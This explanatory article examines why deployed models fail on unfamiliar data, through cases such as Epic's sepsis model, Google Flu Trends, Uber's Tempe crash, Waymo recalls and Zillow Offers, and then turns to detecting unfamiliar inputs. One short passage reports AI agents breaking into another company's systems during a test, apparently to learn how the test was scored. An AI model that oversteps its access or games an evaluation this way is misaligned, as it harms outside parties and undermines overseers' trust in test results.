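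The figures for OpenAI's release come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI has not published which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, so mathematicians cannot work out what those problems have in common. Some of the claimed solutions may also be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI soon withdrew 3 of the 722 papers, all from the group without Lean proofs. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, recommends treating claims that one agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until other people can use the model.

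A model can also fail on a problem that it sometimes solves. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once in further attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts. A user who tried either of those two just once could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

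Most of the remaining problems were tried between two and five times without success. A few failures are weak evidence about any single problem. Three failures in a row rule out only a success rate above about 63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning as for the self-driving cars. The evidence is stronger for the group as a whole, because 172 completed attempts at 56 problems produced no solution.

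In mathematics, a model that usually fails can still be useful, because the proof checker Lean rejects incorrect proofs and one correct proof is enough. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 per attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, which may be a modest price for an important result. Hospitals have no such check for diagnoses. If a model classifies 70 per cent of tissue samples from a new hospital correctly, doctors receive wrong results for the other 30 per cent with no sign that they are wrong.

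## Follow-up studies of models in use

A hospital can compare thousands of a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients, which can reveal errors that doctors may not have noticed at the time. Because this comparison covers ordinary cases as well as unusual ones, it can measure how often the model fails in practice, but it is less useful for finding out why.

### The Epic sepsis model

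Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that gives every patient a sepsis score, updated every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

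In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model reached 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

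The Epic Sepsis Model raised no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. The cases it caught included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified these 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

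Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic developed the model. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already started treatment, much as the skin-cancer classifier relied on surgeons' ink. The Michigan researchers prevented this by excluding scores produced after a clinician had intervened. A later research team suspects, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), that some of the model's other inputs also reflect what clinicians already believe.

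If Singh is right, much of the gap comes from poor original design rather than new situations. But the Michigan patients also came from a different hospital and a later period than Epic's training data, and those differences may have contributed. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* gives a second-hand account of an analysis by STAT, a health news site, in which the model's predictive value fell significantly over time. An original design flaw would not by itself cause such a decline.

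A model that is poor at distinguishing between patients can still give some useful warnings. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotic treatment without increasing harmful overtreatment.

### The revised version

Epic started work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that did not exist when the first version was developed. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm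 criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The earlier and updated versions of the model scored the same patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the updated version's improvement.

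| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

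Version 2 is also unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory, a health system in Atlanta. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60 per cent to 42 per cent at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory.

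All four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients, so the study cannot show how well the model would work without tuning. The cut-off score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more cases.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external tests had given version 1 an AUC of anywhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In the study by Wong and colleagues, all four health systems used the same definition of sepsis, so the definition cannot explain why the AUC of version 1 varied from 0.65 to 0.84. The patients, their care or the way staff recorded it must have differed in ways that affected the model's performance. At its best site, about a decade after Epic collected the training data, the model's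 AUC slightly exceeded the range Epic had originally reported, so age alone had not made it inaccurate.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used internet searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure from doctors' reports, but one to two weeks later. Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. In the next season, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

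All the outbreaks in Google Flu Trends' training data were seasonal. In spring 2009, a new flu virus caused a pandemic, and Flu Trends missed its first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated how much flu-like illness exceeded its usual level for the time of year. Flu Trends showed only 3 per cent of the excess in the CDC's data.

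Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) examined the searches to find out why the model had failed, in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Nearly half the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less during the pandemic than the earlier pattern implied. But searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC's figures closely. The search data still contained a useful signal, but data from past seasons gave no basis for weighting it more heavily in the model. The CDC's figures may also have become less comparable with those from past seasons, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

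Google retrained the model in September 2009 on data that included the first wave. From August to December, the new version's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one. Six of those weeks were in the new version's training data, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. The old version's estimates were far too low but still had a correlation of 0.92 with the CDC's figures, because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together.

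After its recovery, Google's retrained flu model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). In early 2013, its estimates were more than double the CDC's. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates partly to news about flu, which prompted more people to search. Lazer and colleagues accept that the news coverage may have contributed but doubt that it could explain two years of errors, since the model had handled earlier flu scares.

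Lazer and colleagues consider changes to Google's search engine a more likely cause of the model's errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun returning possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more searches about flu without any more illness. This would be concept drift, because the same number of searches would now indicate less flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors. But this evidence is indirect, because Google never published the model's 45 searches and Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones with a public tool.

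"The Parable of Google Flu" also criticises the original design of Google Flu Trends. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches unrelated to flu were bound to fit because they were popular in winter. Google's engineers had removed searches about high school basketball for this reason. A model that partly detected winter would struggle with a pandemic that began in spring.

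A simple projection from earlier CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36 per cent lower than Flu Trends. Combining the two and correcting for Flu Trends' recent errors lowered the error by 52 per cent. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but Google was not using the CDC's reports to correct the model as it ran. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

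### How models age

Epic's model and Flu Trends became well known partly because they did badly, so they are weak evidence of how often models decline. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decline in four standard types of model, from a simple linear one to a neural network. They trained each type on 32 data sets covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital's clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 stocks, which gave 128 pairs of model and data.

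The deployments were simulations on past records. In each one, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a later date. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

relative error = mean squared error at a given age / mean squared error when new

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. They repeated this for many dates, which let them plot the error against the model's age instead of the calendar date.

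"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" (2022) reported that performance declined over time in 91 per cent of the model-dataset pairs tested. In some pairs, the error grew gradually, no faster than linearly, and sometimes fell again. In others, the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one set of weather data, a neural network's error began to rise sharply after about a year, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate for several years.

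In a third pattern, the median error hardly changed but the spread widened. In a made-up example, half of all new models might have a relative error between 0.9 and 1.1, and half of all two-year-old models might have one between 0.5 and 3, with a median near 1 in both groups. A developer who tracked only the median would not see that users had become much more likely to get a bad model.

The 91 per cent figure calls for some caution, because Vela and colleagues do not specify how large an increase in error counted as decline. They also included only pairs that predicted well at first, and some of those probably did so by luck, which would make later results look worse. Luck could account for some of the small declines, but not the abrupt failures. The stock results may also reflect a known limitation of random forests, which average outcomes from their training data and so cannot predict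 a price above the highest in their training year.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data, because one model can decline while another stays accurate on the same data. Their results do show that a shift need not cause a failure, as the two forecasting models in the electricity example suggest. But a trained model is a fixed rule, so its expected error would not change over time if the mix of inputs and the outcomes that go with them stayed exactly the same. When a model declined, something in the data must therefore have changed, even if the change was too subtle to see in a chart of prices or waiting times. The researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but the other inputs, or how they relate to that quantity, could still have changed.

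### When a model changes its own data

These simulations leave out feedback, which can make real models perform worse over time. People act on a model's predictions, and their actions change the data the model later receives.

Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40 per cent risk of a complication. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, so only about 20 of the patients develop it. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although it helped to prevent about 20 complications. If the developer retrains the model on these records without including the treatment, the new version will estimate a 20 per cent risk for such patients. Doctors may then treat fewer of them, and complications will rise again.

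Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and staff had taken a culture to look for infection and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. A patient with organ damage from another cause might then count as a sepsis case, and the alert would count as correct. Only version 2 was sending alerts during the study, so this effect would favour it over version 1.

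Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give reasons to think it was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. Feedback is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though some change in which patients received the diagnosis is possible even with a stable overall rate.

### Retraining

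When a model's performance declines, developers usually retrain it on recent data. If households replace their heaters, an electricity model will learn the new demand at 5°C from a year of new records. But developers need to know the correct outcomes soon enough to use them. They can learn a flight's delay the same day, but may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan.

Deciding how much past data to keep is also hard, because old records may be out of date but a short recent period may lack important situations. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more strongly and had higher peaks.

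Each retraining can also introduce new faults, and the model may lose something it had learned before. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have therefore preferred to avoid automatic retraining. Replacing an outdated model whose weaknesses are known means having to test the new one.

Retraining works only after somebody has recorded the new situation. Google could retrain Flu Trends on pandemic data in September 2009 because the first wave had already passed. The retraining helped with the second wave but did not protect the model against later changes to the search engine.

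### Telling the causes apart

A drop in a model's measured performance can come from a shift, a weakness the original test missed, or a change in how people record outcomes. Suppose a model catches 60 of a hospital's 100 recorded cases of a disease. The hospital then adopts a broader definition that adds 100 milder cases, of which the model catches 30. It now catches 90 of 200 cases, so its measured success rate has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, even though neither the model nor the patients have changed.

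*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with self-driving cars. California requires companies to report on their road tests, including how often the self-driving system disengages. But companies choose different routes and conditions, and the state has changed its reporting rules, so a rise in reported events could mean worse software, harder roads or fuller reporting. Crash counts are also hard to compare, because a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes even if its cars are equally safe.

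Better comparisons can separate some of these causes. Running an old and a new model on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did, keeps the patients and the definition constant. To test whether a change of definition explains a decline, researchers can apply one definition to both the old and the new records. In the Epic case, the Michigan researchers could have scored the model on their patients using Epic's original definition of sepsis as well as their own. An AUC near 0.8 would have suggested that the definition and timing of sepsis explained most of the gap, while one near 0.63 would have suggested that the change of hospital or period did.

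None of these comparisons can account for outcomes that nobody recorded. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, if the staff and the model both missed a patient's sepsis and it therefore went untreated, the patient would count as not having sepsis, and the lack of an alert would count as a correct prediction.

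## Investigations of single failures

Investigators can reconstruct a single failure to learn what the system detected, how it responded and what the people responsible for it were doing. These details can help them determine whether the system failed because its training data did not contain the situation.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

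The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
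| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software used an object's past positions and the usual goal of its class to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It therefore kept predicting that the woman would stand still or travel alongside the car, while she was walking into the car's path.

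The goals that Uber's software assigned to pedestrians did not include crossing a road away from a marked crossing. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The situation was familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from marked crossings. Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers for this. The classifier may still have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, which could explain why its classification of the woman kept changing. This is a guess, because none of the NTSB's findings concerns the training data. But a lack of examples would not explain the whole failure, because the woman's successive positions showed her moving across the road however the software classified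 her, and Uber chose to design the software to discard them.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This version included several changes, so the simulation does not show which of them would have been enough.

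### Braking and supervision

The car did not brake hard even when its software predicted a collision. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software waited one second for the driver to take over. If it could then still avoid a collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

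Uber's system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 miles per hour with the same maximum deceleration. Both the one-second wait and the slow build-up of braking therefore made the crash worse.

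The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched this off during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British organisation, Thatcham Research, tested the same model of car physically with a dummy and found that it either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

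The employee behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings of its drivers.

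### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the car was empty and that the water swept it away. The article places the event in the San Antonio area but gives the date as 21 April.

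Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The company owns all of them, so it carried out the recall by changing how they operated. Waymo's recall notice to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed."

The car had therefore detected the danger but responded wrongly. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a shallow puddle, and it is hard to judge water's depth from its surface. Waymo may have had too few examples of deep water on fast roads, or it may have had enough but set the threshold for stopping too high. The notice does not establish which. As an interim solution, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which helps in either case. In May, it was still working on a permanent solution.

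### Closed roads and construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. It was the company's sixth recall, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

The amended notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 dated events. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May.

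Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. For example, a car might move between two cones to keep its distance from a truck. Training on more examples of construction zones could help with recognition, but it would help less if the software had recognised the zone and ranked the truck as the greater danger.

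Construction on freeways is common, so Waymo's experience almost certainly included it, though perhaps not a particular arrangement of signs and cones. After the events in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs at a ramp, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. This did not prevent the events in the Bay Area, where cars drove between cones. Waymo then updated its software in June to address recognition and priorities, and to make cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

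Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake when they reach the same closed road. A calculation that treats each car's trips as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of such clusters.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

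Waymo had prepared for traffic lights without power. The company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. On the day of one power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

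Suppose staff can answer 50 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait when 40 requests arrive each minute, but when 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 500 others ahead of it and takes ten minutes to reach the front.

Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars had therefore dealt with unlit junctions before, but not with so many at once. Testing one car at one junction, however often, would not have revealed the problem. According to a legal commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the stopped cars were also blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately.

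This explanation comes from Waymo. The company does not say how many junctions its cars got stuck at, so the 7,000 crossings do not give a success rate. Its planned changes do fit the explanation, since they include giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively.

### Rare failures and average safety

None of these events shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In its statement on the power cut, Waymo reports more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", but gives no crash rates. By the RAND study's figures, that distance is long enough to compare injuries usefully, but not deaths.

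Suppose a fleet halved the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, preventing about 38 of them. Even if a fault in its handling of floods caused three of the remaining injuries, the fleet would still be much safer on average. The fault would be worth repairing anyway, and people in a city with frequent floods would face a higher risk from it than the average.

A fair comparison would need crash rates for human drivers on similar roads. Crash rates also exclude some failures. For example, a car that blocks a junction during a power cut can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

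### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes, renovated them and resold them through a business called Zillow Offers. On 2 November 2021, the company announced that it would close the business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the announcement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for.

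It had bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The loss in value comes to about $31,000 for each home bought, or 8 per cent of the average price of the homes sold. (The homes it bought may have been cheaper or more expensive than those it sold.)

House prices had risen very quickly during the pandemic, so a model trained mostly on earlier years could easily have misjudged how long the rise would last. That would be an example of a model failing in a situation its data did not contain. But Zillow did not explain in its statement why its forecasts were wrong, and some of its shareholders blame the managers instead.

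Zillow's shareholders sued the company, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it started a programme called Project Ketchup, and purchasing managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the shareholders also allege that Zillow had missed its purchase targets because the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising.

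If the allegations are true, the largest increases were almost as big as the average loss per home, so they could account for much of that loss. But 7 per cent was the alleged maximum, and the average increase may have been much smaller. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2022, but it was on hold during an appeal in late 2024, according to the shareholders' law firm Hagens Berman (2024).

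Both explanations may be partly right. If the algorithm underestimated a sudden rise in prices, managers could have raised its offers in response, and those offers would have been too high once the rise slowed. One could separate the two causes by comparing the eventual sale prices with the algorithm's original offers, before any increase. The forecasts were at fault if the original offers were also too high, and the increases were at fault if the original offers were about right.

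A company can lose money in this business even if its model is accurate on average, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 80 per cent of owners accept the high offers and 20 per cent accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 per home it buys. The homes it buys then differ from those on which it tested its model. This distribution shift happens in every housing market, so it would not by itself explain a sudden loss.

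Zillow's strategy made forecast errors more costly. It was buying homes about three times as fast as it sold them, and it said in its announcement that it could renovate and resell only a limited number. The longer a home stayed unsold, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price. Barton also said that expanding the business would make the company's earnings too volatile. A smaller business might have survived the same percentage error.

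### How to attribute a failure

These cases suggest four kinds of cause, each of which calls for different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the data | Adding examples of the situation, and changing nothing else, prevents the failure | Uber's classifier and a person pushing a bicycle |
| Known case badly handled | The developers had planned for the situation, or the system detected it, but the response was wrong | Waymo's car slowing down for deep water |
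| Wrong objective | The system or its managers pursued a target that conflicted with the intended result | Zillow's alleged pursuit of purchase targets |
| Faulty surrounding system | Better supervision, staffing or backup equipment would have prevented the harm | Waymo's backlog of requests |

One failure can have several of these causes. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's emergency brakes might have too. Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 makes little sense, because either measure might have been enough alone.

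The categories can also overlap. In the CoinRun experiments, a gap in the training data led an agent to learn the wrong goal. In other cases, a data gap alone does not explain the failure. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

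Investigators also have to decide how precisely to describe the situation. No earlier record could match the Tempe crash in every detail, including the street, the lighting and the bicycle, so a detailed enough description makes every failure look like a gap in the data. "A pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing" is more useful, because it describes a danger that Uber could have planned for and had trained its drivers to expect.

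The best evidence would come from changing one thing at a time and repeating the situation in a simulation. For Uber's car, engineers could have kept the old classifier but stopped the software from discarding past positions, then changed the classifier but let the software keep discarding them. Developers could also search their training data for similar cases and publish what they find. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both of Waymo's recall notices.

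## Whether a system can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. The tumour classifiers described earlier made far more errors at a new hospital than at familiar ones. A pathologist could have caught many of the extra errors if the programs had flagged the doubtful images. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score can stay high when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

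A typical classifier computes a score z for each class it knows and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all known classes)

These probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a program trained to recognise only dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox and computes a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Its confidence in "dog" is e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98 per cent. That would be reasonable if the animal had to be one or the other, but the formula leaves no probability for anything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a program may even label an aeroplane a cat or a dog with high confidence, if the picture contains the features it uses to tell the two apart.

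### Noisy outcomes and missing experience

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. In the electricity example, the daily scatter is aleatoric. The uncertainty about demand at 35°C is mostly epistemic, and recording demand on a few hot days would remove most of it.

A model's confidence score can be low because an input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that image models were much less certain about ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label than about others, even though these photographs came from the same collection as the training data. When the researchers used the models' uncertainty to separate these photographs from pictures of new classes, the AUC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

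### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, before applying the softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With T = 2, the fox's scores become 2.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" falls to 88 per cent. A real dog with the same original scores also gets 88 per cent, so the correction cannot distinguish the fox from the dog.

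An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. The two electricity models agree closely between 5 and 25°C, but their forecasts for 35°C are 5 gigawatts apart. That gap is a useful warning that 35°C is unfamiliar, even though both forecasts are too low.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differed more and more from the training set. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test photographs at five levels of strength. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error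 rose sharply as the distortion increased. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the input categories at random, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

Ensembles of ten networks did best in most tests, though five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) did not match them under strong distortion, so the ensemble's size alone does not explain its advantage. But every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the test data became less like the training data. With most methods, models trained only on digits gave confident answers when shown pictures of letters.

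An ensemble can also fail to flag an unfamiliar situation if all its members make the same assumption, because they may agree on a wrong forecast. Suppose many forecasters each fit a straight line to their own sample of 21 days between 5 and 25°C. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.2 gigawatts for a day at 15°C and about 0.75 for a day at 35°C, so they disagree more outside the range of their data. If each forecaster has 1,000 more days from the same range, the standard deviation at 35°C falls to about 0.1, and they agree almost perfectly on a forecast that is 15 gigawatts too low. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier whose last layer allowed for uncertainty about its weights. As the training data grew, this uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The weather models trained without strong cyclones likewise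 agreed on forecasts that greatly underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength.

### Distance from the training data

A program can also measure how far an input lies from the cases it trained on. This is easy when the input is a single number, such as a temperature. A reading of 35°C is 10 degrees above the hottest day in the training data and more than three standard deviations above the average. The same check would catch a thermometer that switched to Fahrenheit and reported a 25°C day as 77.

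Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so developers usually measure distance between features, the internal values a network computes to reach its answer. The network learns only features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats.

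Detection of unfamiliar images improves slowly as models get larger and learn more features. In one study, researchers looked for the best result any method could achieve with a given set of features. They trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large model trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUC (where 1 is perfect) stayed below 0.95 on the hardest comparison. Real detectors did worse, partly because there was no way to tell in advance which features would matter. The features that best distinguished one collection of new images worked poorly for others.

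Another approach is to estimate how common each input is in the training data and flag the rare ones. But rarity alone does not show that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar measurements follow one of the same width centred on 2. Measurements of 2 and −2 are equally rare in the familiar data, but only the 2 is likely to be unfamiliar.

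Li and colleagues tested ways of detecting unfamiliar images on 14 image models, setting the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Detectors that relied on confidence or similar scores also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of images from new classes.

### Doubt in language models

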